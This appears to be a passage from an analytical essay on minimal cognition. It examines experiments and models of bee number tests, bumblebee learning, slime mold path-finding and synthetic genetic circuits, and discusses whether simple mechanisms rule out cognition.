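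50 + 200 × exp(−(*s* − *f*)² / (2 × 2.5²)),

where *s* is the spatial frequency of the card and *f* is the neuron's preferred value. The decision neuron adds up the signals from all seven, giving each a weight. After each rewarded or punished choice, the model adjusts the weights so that the decision neuron responds more strongly to the rewarded card than to the other one. To choose between two new cards, the model compares the decision neuron's responses to them.

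A version with only two of the sensory neurons shows how this can rank a blank card correctly. Suppose training on "fewer" has given the neuron that responds most to zero a weight of +1 and the neuron that responds most to six a weight of −1.

| Spatial frequency of the card | Neuron preferring 0 | Neuron preferring 6 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 106 | 195 | −89 |
| 1 | 235 | 77 | 158 |
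| 0 (blank) | 250 | 61 | 189 |

The blank card gets the highest total, although it wasn't used in training, because training favored low spatial frequencies and a blank card has the lowest possible. The full model was run as 50 simulated bees with different starting values. It applied its rule to new shapes, to larger numbers of shapes than it had trained on, and to blank cards, which it treated as the low end of the scale.

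The bees' success in 2018 therefore doesn't show that they represented number, because a system that measured only spatial frequency would also have succeeded. The model can't show that bees use spatial frequency, and whether such a small network could be cognitive is a separate question. The evidence about real bees comes from the second and third tests.

### Measuring the cards as a bee sees them

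In *Stimuli that fit*, Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026) replied by measuring the cards again, using the range of spatial frequencies that a honeybee can perceive. Its eight authors include all five from the 2018 paper. They argue that earlier analyses left out low spatial frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark on which bees' vision depends, and so may have created a false link between spatial frequency and number. ScienceAlert reports that the link was much less consistent in the new measurements, because extra shapes did not always add detail that a bee could see. The researchers concluded that spatial frequency does not explain the bees' choices and that the bees were truly processing number.

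This is a serious objection to the nine-neuron model as an account of real bees. The model learns because the rewarded cards have consistently higher or lower spatial frequencies than the others. If that difference isn't consistent at the level of detail bees can see, they could not have used the shortcut. The next step would be to retrain the model with the corrected figures and see whether it still passes.

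The reanalysis does much less to explain the bees' behavior in 2021, because measuring the cards differently doesn't change which ones the bees chose. When every card had two shapes, the bees still preferred some cards over others, depending on their training. If spatial frequency was not the reason, something else besides number was. Edge length followed number slightly more closely than spatial frequency did, and convex hull also varied in both tests. The neural network could use edge length instead of spatial frequency without a change in design.

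In an interview with Giusti (2026) in *The Math Skills of Honey Bess*, Zanon said that the bees' choices fit number better than the size, shape, arrangement or occupied space of the groups. The paper's wording is narrower, contrasting numerical reasoning with "relying on spatial frequency alone" in a sentence quoted in Popular Science's *Honeybees understand basic math*. Ruling out spatial frequency leaves the other cues as possible explanations, and it doesn't explain why bees that could use number chose against it.

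Supporters of number sense could extend Zanon's argument to the remaining cues. Bees can only use the edges they can see, and the visible edge length may correlate less closely with number than the printed edge length does. The argument is less promising for convex hull, because a blurred image still shows roughly how far a group of shapes spreads. But convex hull correlated only loosely with number on these cards, so it seems unlikely to explain the bees' choices on its own.

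Any such calculation also depends on distance. *Effects of object motion on visual acuity in honeybees* chose its test objects around known limits of bee vision, about 0.6 to 3 degrees of the visual field. A shape one centimeter wide spans 0.6 degrees from 95 centimeters away and 3 degrees from 19 centimeters. From two centimeters away it spans about 28 degrees, so a bee inspecting a card that closely could see details it would miss from across the arena. An analysis of what bees can see therefore needs evidence of where they are when they decide.

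A better experiment would train new bees on cards where edge length, convex hull and visible spatial frequency were all unrelated to number. If those bees then chose by number in a cue-conflict test, the 2021 result would show only which cue bees prefer when several are available. If they never learned the task, even though they could see the shapes clearly, that would be evidence against a usable sense of number.

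### Scanning time as another possible cue

For *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* (2020), MaBouDi, Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues filmed 40 bumblebees that had learned to tell one item from three, or two from four. The bees hovered a centimeter or two in front of a pattern and inspected its items one by one. They went back to an item less than 1% of the time. They also applied this learning to new shapes, colors and numbers. Some of the new patterns had less total color on the side with more items, so a preference for more color could not explain those choices.

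People can usually see that there are three objects on a table without inspecting each one. Zanon describes honeybees' number sense similarly, as a fast estimate that requires no counting. The filmed bumblebees apparently didn't do this. *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* cites evidence that bumblebees can't tell complex patterns apart when the patterns flash only briefly on a screen. Honeybees may differ, but they could be filmed in the same way to find out.

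Inspecting each item once might be a first step in counting, but it also creates another continuous cue, because a pattern with more items takes longer to inspect. MaBouDi and colleagues suggest that bees could compare the time they spend on each pattern, or add up the changes in what they see as they fly past it. Either method would let a bee choose correctly without representing number.

Bumblebees do seem able to use time as a cue. In *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris*, Davidson, Nanda and colleagues (2025) trained them to choose between two yellow circles that flashed on a screen for different lengths of time. Their two experiments show how to separate the cue being tested from others that usually accompany it.

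| | Long flash | Short flash | Same for both circles | Different besides duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | One flash of 5 or 2.5 seconds per cycle | One flash of 1 or 0.5 seconds per cycle | Number of flashes | Total light |
| Experiment 2 | 2.5 seconds on, 2.5 seconds off | 0.5 seconds on, 0.5 seconds off | Total light | Number of flashes |

A bee could have solved the first experiment by comparing total light, since the long flash gave five times as much, and the second by comparing how often the circles flashed. Only duration would have worked in both. Sixteen of 20 bees in the first experiment and 17 of 21 in the second chose correctly more than half the time, though a typical bee was right only about 62% of the time in the first and 58% in the second.

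However, the two experiments used different bees, so the first group may have used total light and the second the number of flashes. Davidson and colleagues consider this less likely than a single explanation for both. They could check by training bees on the first experiment's flashes and then testing them on the second's without further training. Bees that had learned about duration should still choose correctly, while bees that had learned about total light should have no preference.

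If bumblebees can judge the duration of a flash, they might also judge how long they spend scanning a pattern. The first ability doesn't show that they have the second, but the possibility is worth testing in number experiments. An experimenter could space the items so that two take as long to inspect as four, film the bees to confirm that the times match, and see whether the bees still choose by number.

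### Connected and broken strings

Problem-solving tests raise the same difficulty. In a common one, an animal sees food it can reach only by pulling a string. The experimenter offers two strings, one attached to the food and one with a gap. An animal that pulls the attached string may understand that the connection matters.

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks*, put artificial flowers under a transparent table and let bumblebees pull either a connected string or a broken one. Bees with no experience of strings showed no preference, with 10 of 21 pulling the connected string first. After practice with connected strings, bees pulled the connected one 76% of the time. When the broken string pointed straight at its flower, so that only the gap distinguished it, 17 of 18 trained bees still pulled the connected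 string first. Trained bees also preferred the connected string after the researchers changed the string color.

The researchers suspected that the bees had learned to recognize the picture of a string attached to a flower, which looks like a lollipop. They tested this by coiling the strings, which changed the picture but left the connection intact. The bees then chose at close to chance, with 11 of 20 pulling the connected string first when only that string was coiled, and 10 of 19 when both were.

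In another experiment, the researchers covered the table during training so that bees looking from above could not see the string attached to the flower. Those bees still preferred the connected string in the test, but during training they could see the lollipop shape once they had pulled the flower out. The researchers then hid that view too. Of ten bees trained this way, five pulled the connected string first, and over the whole test the group pulled it less often than expected by chance.

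Together these results are good evidence that the bees' preference depended on a familiar image, but they are less decisive about whether bees can understand connection. A bee with coarse vision might not see whether a coiled string is broken, because the coil packs it into a small space. The researchers could check this by rewarding bees directly for telling continuous coils from broken ones. If the bees learned this, poor eyesight would not explain their failure in the string test.

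The last group also had less to learn from, because the bees never saw that a string was attached to the flower they obtained. They chose the connected string less often than chance, which fits neither explanation, whereas random choice would have fit both. With only ten bees, the result may be a fluke. Image matching explains most of the results, but it should not be treated as the complete account until it explains this one too.

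### A box that takes two steps

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box with sugar water under a clear rotating lid. To reach the sugar water, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid.

Three colonies had access to closed boxes without a trained bee to watch, two for 36 hours over 12 days and one for 72 hours over 24 days. None of their bees opened a box, and a bee pushed a blue tab fully aside only once. A general inability to solve puzzles probably doesn't explain this failure, because 13 bees from two colonies in the team's earlier work had learned on their own to open a box that needed only one push.

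Even training bees to open the new box was difficult. They would not push the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it, and the full training took about two days. The researchers then paired each of 15 untrained observers with a trained demonstrator for at most 13.3 hours. Five observers learned to open the box alone, although they had never received a reward for pushing the blue tab. Two of them opened ten or more boxes in later solo sessions.

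Bridges and colleagues suggest that the five successful observers may have learned a single rewarded action, without understanding that the blue tab had to move before the red one could. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs separately, while others squeezed between them in one continuous movement, and all five observers had watched a demonstrator that squeezed. An observer following closely behind would have made much the same movement and reached the sugar soon afterward. Trained demonstrators also often pushed the blocked red tab before turning to the blue one, which would be surprising if they understood why the order mattered.

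But the evidence for the simpler explanation is also limited. Five of the ten observers paired with squeezing demonstrators succeeded, and none of the five paired with other demonstrators did. Fisher's exact test, which Gagliano's team used with peas, gives a p-value of about 0.10 for that difference. Four of the five observers without a squeezing demonstrator also came from the same colony. All six observers from that colony failed, including two that had watched squeezing demonstrators, so those bees may have been poorer learners.

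An experiment could randomly assign the two techniques within each colony and include boxes whose tabs move by a hidden mechanism, with no demonstrator. If observers learned from the moving tabs alone, they would not have needed to follow another bee. Either way, the comparison with the untrained colonies would still support the main claim that bumblebees can learn from others something they are very unlikely to discover alone.

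### Testing the rival explanation too

Under Morgan's canon, we would favor the simpler explanation in each of these disputes, but simpler explanations also make predictions that can fail. If bees use spatial frequency, their choices should follow it when everything else is equal. If observers learn a single squeezing movement, they should learn better from demonstrators that squeeze. A skeptic who proposes such an explanation has shown that the original claim is uncertain, but needs further evidence to show that the simpler explanation is correct.

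Testing one cue at a time can also mislead. If a bee has learned to use both edge length and convex hull, it can still succeed when the experimenter holds either one constant, by using the other. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the bee had used neither. MaBouDi and colleagues therefore recommend varying all the continuous cues during training and then testing them together. They describe a bumblebee experiment that offered ten displays at once, some with the same number of shapes but different edge lengths or areas. A bee that used edge length would have preferred one of two displays with equal numbers, but the bees did not.

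The order of an animal's choices can reveal strategies that its total score doesn't show. In another experiment, members of the same team trained bumblebees to choose shapes by relative size, and the bees scored well above chance. Their successive choices showed that partway through training they had started repeating whatever choice had just been rewarded and switching after a failure. Success across different senses would be even stronger evidence that an animal uses number. Monkeys have matched the total number of shapes and tones in a sequence to a picture with that many squares, and they couldn't have used edge length to count the tones.

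Both explanations also need to refer to things that the subject can perceive. Researchers on each side of the bee dispute began with features of a printed card, such as its number of shapes or its spatial frequency, but a bee can respond only to what its eyes can detect. In Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test*, Howard warns that ignoring an animal's perspective can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate its abilities. The warning applies equally to both explanations, and it would also apply to a language model, which receives text in chunks. Before the next test, an experimenter could reward bees for distinguishing two cards with equal numbers of shapes but different edge lengths. If the bees couldn't learn to tell them apart, edge length would not be a plausible explanation for their success with number on similar cards.

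## Explaining how a slime mold solves problems

Once experimenters know what a subject responds to, they can ask what inside it produces the response. The slime mold *Physarum* suits this question because its tubes are wide enough for experimenters to watch them working, and two short equations reproduce its most famous result.

### A maze that was full at the start

Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth (2000) reported in *Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* that *Physarum* can find the shortest path between two points in a maze. They cut the maze out of plastic film and laid it on agar gel. *Physarum* avoids dry film, so the gaps served as corridors. According to a passage from the paper reproduced by Science Buddies, an educational website, they put pieces of slime mold in the corridors, and these spread and merged into a single cell that filled the maze. They put blocks of agar containing ground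 oats at the start and end. The cell withdrew from the dead ends and then from the longer routes, until a single tube joined the two blocks along the shortest of the four possible routes.

This slime mold already occupied every corridor and touched both blocks of food, so unlike a rat put into a maze, it did not have to search for food and could not take a wrong turn. The experiment is good evidence that the cell can keep an efficient connection and dismantle worse ones, but not that it can explore or plan. It isn't evidence of learning either, and Reid notes that researchers have never had a slime mold solve the same labyrinth twice.

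Later descriptions sometimes omit this detail. Dębińska (2026), in *Model organism as boundary object*, writes that the slime mold found "the shortest route of escape" from the maze, though it ended the experiment stretched between the two food sources inside. Reid describes the setup accurately but still counts the result as navigation, because some autonomous machines also plan a path by mapping an area and then improving the route. However, a machine can compare routes before it moves, whereas the slime mold has to build them all.

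### How flow selects the shorter tube

Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, explained the cell's withdrawal by the flow of fluid through its tubes. The flow through a tube is

*Q* = *D* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / *L*,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the pressures at its two ends and *L* is its length. *D* is its conductivity, or how easily fluid passes through it. Conductivity rises with the fourth power of the radius, so a tube twice as wide conducts 16 times as well. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid widen, and tubes that carry little shrink. In the simplest version of the model, with suitable units,

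rate of change of *D* = |*Q*| − *D*.

In the model, one food source pushes fluid out and the other takes it in, and the total flow stays constant. In the real cell the fluid flows back and forth, but Tero and colleagues got essentially the same results when they made the flow alternate. The equations explain why dead ends disappear first. A dead end has no outlet, so no fluid flows through it to maintain the tube.

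Suppose two tubes of length 1 and 2 join the same food sources. Each starts with a conductivity of 0.5, and the total flow is 1. Both tubes have the same pressure difference, *P*, because they share both ends. The flows are therefore 0.5*P* and 0.25*P*, which add up to 1 if *P* is 4/3. The short tube carries 2/3 of the fluid and the long one 1/3. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each conductivity change all the way to the value of its flow before recalculating:

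| Step | Conductivity, short tube | Conductivity, long tube | Flow, short tube | Flow, long tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The ratio of the short tube's conductivity to the long tube's doubles at every step, because the long tube is twice the length of the short one. So the short tube eventually overtakes the long one even if it starts with a lower conductivity. If the short tube began at 0.1 and the long one at 0.9, the short tube would be ahead after four steps.

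The short tube also outlasts the long one if the conductivities change smoothly. Dividing the growth equation by *D* shows that each tube's proportional growth rate is *P*/*L* − 1. Since *P* is the same for both tubes, the shorter one always has the higher rate. Eventually *P* settles at 1, and at that value the short tube stops changing while the long one keeps shrinking.

*Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths* (Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma, 2011) proves that the same rule selects the shortest path in any network that has a single shortest one. The tubes can start at any widths above zero, but a tube of zero width carries no fluid and so can't grow. The proof therefore starts from the same condition as the experiment, in which the slime mold already fills the maze.

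A change in one tube alters the pressures, and so the flow, in all the others. The cell can therefore select a route without any part of it having to measure that route or compare it with another.

The equations may also explain a result that looks psychological. Mori and Koaze gave slime molds a short and a long route around a ring, and Reid reports that their choices depended on the ratio of the two lengths, not the difference. People and many other animals judge magnitudes this way, a pattern known as Weber's law. In the tube model, doubling both lengths leaves each tube's share of the flow unchanged, so only the ratio can matter. A slime mold could therefore follow Weber's law without sharing any mechanism with people.

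### When the shorter tube loses

The shorter tube is certain to win only if growth is proportional to flow, and Tero and colleagues had only qualitative evidence about how tubes grow. They therefore tried other rules. For tubes of length 1 and 2, their formulas give these results:

| Growth depends on | Surviving tubes | Does the starting state matter? |
|---|---|---|
| The square of the flow | One, which is the long tube if it starts with more than four times the conductivity | Yes |
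| The flow | The short tube | No |
| The square root of the flow | Both, with the short tube carrying 80% of the fluid | No |

When tube growth rises more steeply with flow, the model reaches a result sooner but can settle on the wrong tube. The real cell sometimes keeps more than one tube, and it keeps more of them when it has less food for its size. To reproduce this, Tero and colleagues used an S-shaped rule in which growth levels off at high flows.

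*Novel image-analytic approach reveals new insights* (Rosina and Grube, 2024) summarizes work showing that a tube's width responds to the drag of the fluid on its walls after a delay of one to three minutes. Whether the tube survives depends on the local pressure and on the tube's resistance relative to the rest of the network.

Bonifaci, Facca and colleagues (2020), in *Physarum-Inspired Multi-Commodity Flow Dynamics*, warn against equating the living cell with the algorithm. They point out that the cell's results depend on how much food it gets and where it starts, are only approximately optimal, and are hard to reproduce. The narrow corridors of the original maze also guided it toward nearly straight connections. Two of these authors had helped write the 2011 proof, whose title says that *Physarum* can compute shortest paths. In the later paper they adopt a definition of computing under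 which it does not compute. The two papers agree about what the equations do, so whether *Physarum* computes depends on the definition.

### Comparing a slime mold with Tokyo's railways

For *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design*, Tero, Takagi and colleagues (2010) placed 36 pieces of food on a dish in the positions of cities around Tokyo and put a slime mold at Tokyo's position. The slime mold spread over most of the available land, then thinned out into tubes joining the food. According to Reid, this took about 26 hours. In some trials, the researchers used bright light to keep the slime mold off areas representing mountains and lakes.

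They compared the results with the real rail network, using as a baseline the shortest possible network that joins all the cities:

| Measure | Rail network | Slime mold networks |
|---|---|---|
| Total length, relative to the baseline | 1.8 | 1.75 on average |
| Average distance between cities, relative to the baseline | 0.85 | 0.85 on average |
| Chance that one broken link cuts off part of the network | 4% | 14% with light, 20% without |

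The slime mold networks were close to the railways in total length and travel distance. Tero and colleagues describe the railways as marginally more resilient, but a random break was at least three times as likely to split a slime mold network as to split the rail network.

This is better evidence of exploration than the maze, because the cell began at one point and had to reach the other food. It also shows that a cell with no central control can strike a good balance between keeping a network short and making travel easy. It doesn't show that the cell solved the engineers' problem, which involved passengers, land and money. Some of the resemblance also came from the layout, because the researchers supplied the coastline and the positions of the cities, and any two short networks joining the same points will tend to share links between close neighbors.

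Tero and colleagues also extended the tube model to many food sources. At each step, the model picked two of them at random, one to push fluid out and one to take it in. Some settings produced networks with a better ratio of resilience to length than either the railways or the slime mold's networks, while others produced networks that closely resembled the railways. The researchers picked these settings from a range that also produced much sparser and much denser networks, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the real cell follows this exact rule.

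Dębińska examined how researchers make slime mold and human networks comparable. In 2024 she watched a team in Toulouse that hoped to improve internet infrastructure. The team photographed 700 slime mold networks, converted the tubes into straight lines, checked each drawing by hand, and described the networks by a few measures, such as cost and robustness. The team left out anomalous behavior, such as slime molds that crawled out of the dish and over the walls of the incubator. The drawings also didn't show how each network had formed, though very different processes can produce the same final pattern.

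Dębińska concludes that this procedure creates the analogy with human networks rather than simply revealing it. She also describes projects that go beyond analogy into metaphor. In one, the computer scientist Andrew Adamatzky and a colleague used a slime mold to imitate migration routes from Mexico to the United States, which makes a political process look like a natural one. The word "network" can also mislead, because it can mean either the living tubes or a diagram of them.

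Her criticism is persuasive against inferring from similar diagrams that a slime mold and a rail company work in similar ways. It is less persuasive against a narrow claim about the networks' total length, which is true however the networks formed.

### Following a scent and avoiding a trail

A slime mold can solve some mazes by following a chemical gradient. Adamatzky put food at the center of a circular labyrinth whose walls cut down through the agar, so chemicals from the food could spread only along the corridors. *Physarum* followed them to the center by the shortest route. As Reid says, this is unsurprising, because the chemicals were most concentrated along that route. The oil drop that solved a maze in 2010 also followed a chemical gradient. Solving such a maze is evidence that the slime mold can sense a gradient and move along it, but it is weak evidence of planning, since a cell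 that responds only to its immediate surroundings would also succeed.

A gradient can also lead the wrong way. Reid and colleagues placed a U-shaped barrier between the slime mold and a source of sugar, so moving straight toward the sugar led to a dead end. To test whether avoiding its own slime helps *Physarum* escape, they covered some dishes with slime beforehand so that a cell could not distinguish its own trail. Those cells were much worse at getting around the barrier. This is good evidence that the trail works as a memory outside the body, because the cell's past movements left a record that affected where it went next.

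Reid says that the trail lets the cell build up a map, but a later experiment he describes suggests that the trail marks only where the cell has been, not which way leads out. Smith-Ferguson and colleagues found that the trail helped slime molds in open mazes with obstacles and in simple labyrinths with three paths, but not in complex labyrinths with long dead ends. A cell that had entered a dead end could leave only by crossing its own slime, which it tends to avoid, so it was slow to retrace its steps. With a map, it could have gone back through a familiar corridor to reach an unexplored one.

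### A maze that changes

Reid and Beekman used a harder maze, with more than 32,000 possible routes compared with four in the original. Its junctions represent positions in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. *Physarum* sometimes built a path of minimal length but often a longer one. The researchers then changed the maze. Many slime molds withdrew completely and flowed back in, and after the change they always ended up with a path of minimal length.

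The initial failures show that *Physarum* does not reliably find the shortest path in a complicated network. The recovery suggests that it can rebuild a connection when conditions change. The tube equations alone can't explain that recovery, because they describe how existing tubes widen or shrink, not how a cell advances into empty space. Reid suggests that slime left over from the first attempt may have guided the second.

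The slime molds may have improved because the altered maze was easier, not because they had learned. Testing fresh slime molds in the altered maze would help settle this. The cells did not solve the disc puzzle either, because the researchers had already translated it into corridors.

According to Reid, ant colonies in the same maze settle on the best path faster than the slime mold but adapt less well to changes, probably because they rely more on positive feedback, in which a popular route attracts still more ants. Similarly, with steeper growth rules, the tube model settles on a path quickly but can lock in whichever one gains an early advantage.

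### Choosing between two rows of food

A gambler facing two slot machines has to decide when to stop trying both and stay with the one that has paid better. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) gave slime molds a similar choice. Each cell started between two rows of millimeter-wide agar blocks. One row had more blocks with oats than the other, such as eight instead of four. The first block on each side always contained food, so that the cell would try both sides.

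The cells explored both rows equally when the rows were equally good. When one was better, they explored about seven blocks before advancing mostly along the richer row, or about eleven if the food was placed at random. In many of these random layouts, the poorer row had more food near the start, yet most cells reached the end of the richer row first. They also did so when the rows had equal numbers of food blocks but one had a higher concentration of oats.

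The researchers then compared the cells' movements with ten possible rules. The best fit was a rule under which the probability of moving right is

*R* / (*R* + *L*),

where *R* and *L* are the numbers of food blocks found so far on the right and left, with one added to each. For example, a cell that has found five on the right and two on the left would next move right with a probability of 6/9, or about 67%. Simpler rules, such as continuing in the same direction, fit less well, as did moving toward food in the next block. So did the Gittins index, the mathematically optimal strategy, which also calculates the future value of exploring.

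The poor fit of the next-block rule is evidence against simple attraction to nearby food. The experiment suggests that the cell can combine information from several places over time, but it doesn't show that it counts. Food draws fluid toward it, so each discovery could strengthen the pull toward one side without any part of the cell keeping a total. The best-fitting rule was also the best of only ten, and another might fit better.

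The cells may not have needed to remember the food. Each had enough material to cover both rows, so it could still have been feeding on blocks it had found earlier. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with portions small enough to run out soon after the cells find them. If the cells still favored the side that had provided more food, they would have to be using some lasting trace of it. Even that result would not show that the cells improve with practice, because the researchers tested each one only once. They attribute the cells' efficient strategy to evolution rather than individual learning.

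Latty and Beekman found that *Physarum* can also choose inconsistently. It prefers rich food and darkness, and Reid reports that it will accept brightly lit food if it is at least five times as concentrated as the food in the dark. Latty and Beekman balanced two options so that the cells showed no preference. When they added a third, worse option, the cells began to prefer one of the original two. This decoy effect is irrational because a worse option should not change how the others compare.

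Reid and colleagues point out that humans, starlings, honeybees and gray jays make similar errors. The result suggests that *Physarum* doesn't assign each option a fixed value and that its response to one depends on what else is available. It also shows that a decoy effect doesn't require a brain. But when two species make the same error, that is no better evidence of a shared mechanism than when they succeed at the same task. In a slime mold, a third piece of food might change the choice simply by redirecting fluid between the other two.

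### Models that add rhythm

The original tube model leaves out the pulsing that drives the fluid. Gyllingberg, Tian and Sumpter (2025), in *A minimal model of cognition based on oscillatory and current-based reinforcement processes*, add it by making the inflow at each food source rise and fall. In their smallest example, a two-link route and a three-link route connect two food sources. When the sources pulse in opposite phase, with one at its peak while the other is at its lowest, most of the conductivity ends up on the shorter route.

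If the two sources pulse with equal strength and less than about a third of a cycle apart, the network between them breaks. This is probably because sources pulsing almost together push against each other, so too little fluid passes between them to maintain the tubes. If one source pulses three times as strongly as the other, the shorter route dominates whatever the timing. Experimenters could test the effect of timing in a living slime mold by recording the pulses at two food sources and seeing whether connections fail more often when the pulses coincide.

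The simulation also leaves some particles stranded on the abandoned route. Gyllingberg and colleagues compare these to a memory of failed solutions that might become active again when conditions change. The stranded particles would be better evidence of memory if they altered what the network did next. The researchers also use "minimal cognition" to mean the combination of feedback and oscillation they built into the model, so by their definition the model is cognitive whether or not it finds a path.

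Another model deals with anticipation, as when *Physarum* slowed because a regular cold spell was due, even though it never came. In *Cognition without neurons*, Bruna and Gyllingberg (2025) tried to produce something similar with a reservoir computer, a network whose activity carries traces of its past inputs. Such networks usually need a separate part trained to turn that activity into an answer, but this one has none. Its 48 connected units each have an energy level and a target. A unit with too little energy strengthens its incoming connections and lowers its target, and a unit with too much weakens them and raises its target.

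The researchers exposed the network to a signal that switched on and off for 500 time steps, then left the signal off. At the next step, when the signal would have been on, the pattern of activity across the units matched the earlier "on" pattern almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 1.0, compared with 0.2 for the "off" pattern. After that step, the activity faded and matched neither.

The model shows that units adjusting only to their neighbors and their own needs can briefly continue a rhythm without neurons. A correlation compares the shape of two patterns and ignores their strength, so the repeated pattern may have been much weaker than the original. *Physarum* also needed only three cold spells, and one more, six hours later, revived its slowing, whereas the network's activity died away within a few steps. Bruna and Gyllingberg say they did not set out to model the organism's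 actual mechanism.

An irregular signal would be a useful control for the network, as it would for the slime mold. The researchers could train a second network on a signal with the same number of "on" and "off" steps in random order, except for the last few, which would match the regular signal. If the second network produced the "on" pattern as strongly as the first after the signal stopped, the first was probably repeating its latest inputs rather than anticipating the next one.

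## Deciding whether a simple or unfamiliar mechanism defeats the claim

The simplicity of a mechanism doesn't establish that a system lacks cognition, though that conclusion is sometimes right. Some people conclude that a slime mold wasn't solving anything when two short equations account for its path through a maze. People draw a similar conclusion about bees when a nine-neuron network passes a number test, and about language models when they learn that these programs only predict the next piece of text.

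### The argument from simple mechanism

The argument has three premises:

1. A physical process, such as fluid flowing through tubes, fully explains the behavior.
2. That process is not cognitive.
3. If a noncognitive process fully explains a behavior, the behavior involves no cognition.

Often nobody has shown that the process fully explains the behavior. The tube equations explain how the cell drops longer routes, but not how it advances into empty space. A model that reproduces a behavior shows only that its mechanism would be enough to produce it. The nine-neuron network, for example, shows one way bees could have passed, but not whether they used it.

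Defenders usually dispute the claim that the process is not cognitive by pointing out that human cognition has mechanisms too. A neuron fires because charged particles cross its membrane, and no single crossing is a thought. If having a physical explanation ruled out cognition, people would not be cognitive either. This refutes the view that all mechanisms are disqualifying, but it gives no reason to think this particular process is cognitive, since digestion also has a mechanism. A skeptic can still argue that flow through a slime mold's tubes lacks something neurons provide, such as internal states that can be false. That is a fair argument, but it depends on Adams's definition of cognition, and the simplicity of the tubes does not strengthen it.

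The third premise depends on how one describes the process. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of description: the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. An engineer could explain every digit on a calculator's display by the currents in its circuits, without mentioning addition, and the calculator would still be adding. A skeptic could answer that the slime mold's process is noncognitive at every level. That would preserve the third premise, but the skeptic could no longer support the second just by listing simple parts.

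Keller and Eisenmann criticize a version of the argument about language models, which holds that a model trained only to predict text has probably just memorized patterns. They think this rests on a misunderstanding of optimization. Training determines which outputs score well, but many different procedures could produce those outputs. Similarly, a biologist can't work out how an eye works just from knowing that natural selection favors whatever leaves more offspring.

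### A lookup table and a rule for addition

A mechanism counts against a claim when it works under the test conditions but fails in other cases where the claimed ability should succeed. Suppose two programs both answer 36 + 59 correctly. One looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. The other adds each column and carries. Both answer every question in that range correctly, but only the second can answer 136 + 59, because the table has no entry for it. A table for numbers of up to ten digits would need 10²⁰ entries, while the column method would work unchanged.

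Millière and Rathkopf use this contrast to explain competence. In their view, a model that relied on a giant table would not be competent at addition, because it could not apply what it had stored to new cases. The problem is that the table covers too few questions. Using a table does not itself rule out competence, since someone adding on paper also relies on a memorized table, the hundred sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and the rule for carrying extends it to numbers of any length. So when an investigator finds that a system looks something up, the next step is to find out which questions the lookup can help answer.

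The same mechanism can defeat one claim but not another. The tube model, for example, works only in a maze that the cell has already filled. This limit counts against using the model to explain how a slime mold searches for a route, but not against the claim that the cell can select the shortest of the routes it already occupies.

### Droplets that follow gradients

Chemists have made oil droplets that propel themselves along chemical gradients, much as bacteria swim toward food. In *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition*, Brancazio and Meyer discuss a dilemma that the philosopher Patrick McGivern raised about these droplets. Either they are useful as minimal models of cognition and so are cognitive themselves, or they are not cognitive and so are not useful models of it. The dilemma draws on an account of models in physics. On that account, a simulated fluid with far fewer particles than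 water can explain flow because it shares the essential features of flow and so is an example of it.

Brancazio and Meyer reject the dilemma because they don't think cognition works like flow. Following the basal cognition program, they treat cognition as something that serves an organism's needs, and they think neither the droplets' organization nor their behavior is enough to qualify. A droplet can still show that a behavior doesn't require the internal representations people expected. This seems right. A toy that walks down a ramp without a motor shows that walking needs less control than one might think, but it doesn't show that people walk without control.

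The droplet therefore weakens the inference that bacteria have a memory because they follow a gradient, but it doesn't show that they lack one. Brancazio and Meyer cite an estimate of 8,000 receptors in a bacterium's chemical detection network, with two feedback cycles running at different speeds that let the cell compare chemical levels. An experimenter could test for the difference by raising the concentration everywhere at once. A bacterium that compares the current level with the level a moment ago should change how it swims, while a droplet that moves only because one side meets more of the chemical should not respond.

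### Learning with a few proteins

In *Engineering Basal Cognition*, Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026) designed genetic circuits that would make the bacterium *E. coli* show simple forms of learning. They simulated the circuits but did not build them. In the habituation circuit, a signal molecule binds to a receptor and switches on two genes. One makes the response, a glowing protein. The other makes a repressor, which blocks the gene for the glowing protein. The glowing protein breaks down quickly and the repressor slowly, so the repressor accumulates from one signal to the next and the glow weakens.

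In their equations, the repressor multiplies production of the glowing protein by

1 / (1 + *I*²),

where *I* is the amount of repressor. Suppose, for simplicity, that each signal adds one unit of repressor and that 10% of the total disappears before the next signal, which is close to the rate in their example:

| Signal | Repressor present when it arrives | Response, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
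| First | 0 | 100% |
| Second | 0.90 | 55% |
| Third | 1.71 | 25% |
| Fourth | 2.44 | 14% |
| After a long rest | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |

In the sensitization circuit, the repressor blocks a second repressor that otherwise limits the number of receptors. Each signal then leaves the cell with more receptors, so the next response is larger. Restoring one link from the habituation circuit makes the response first rise and then fall.

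A third circuit responds more strongly to several short signals than to one long signal of the same total length, much as people often remember more when they spread out their studying. This happens because a substance that breaks down in proportion to its amount disappears fastest when there is a lot of it. Suppose the signal produces an activator whose amount halves every hour, and the response continues while at least one unit remains. A single dose of eight units sustains the response for three hours. Two doses of four units, given two hours apart, sustain it for about 4.3 hours, because the second dose arrives just as the first has fallen to one unit and raises the total to five.

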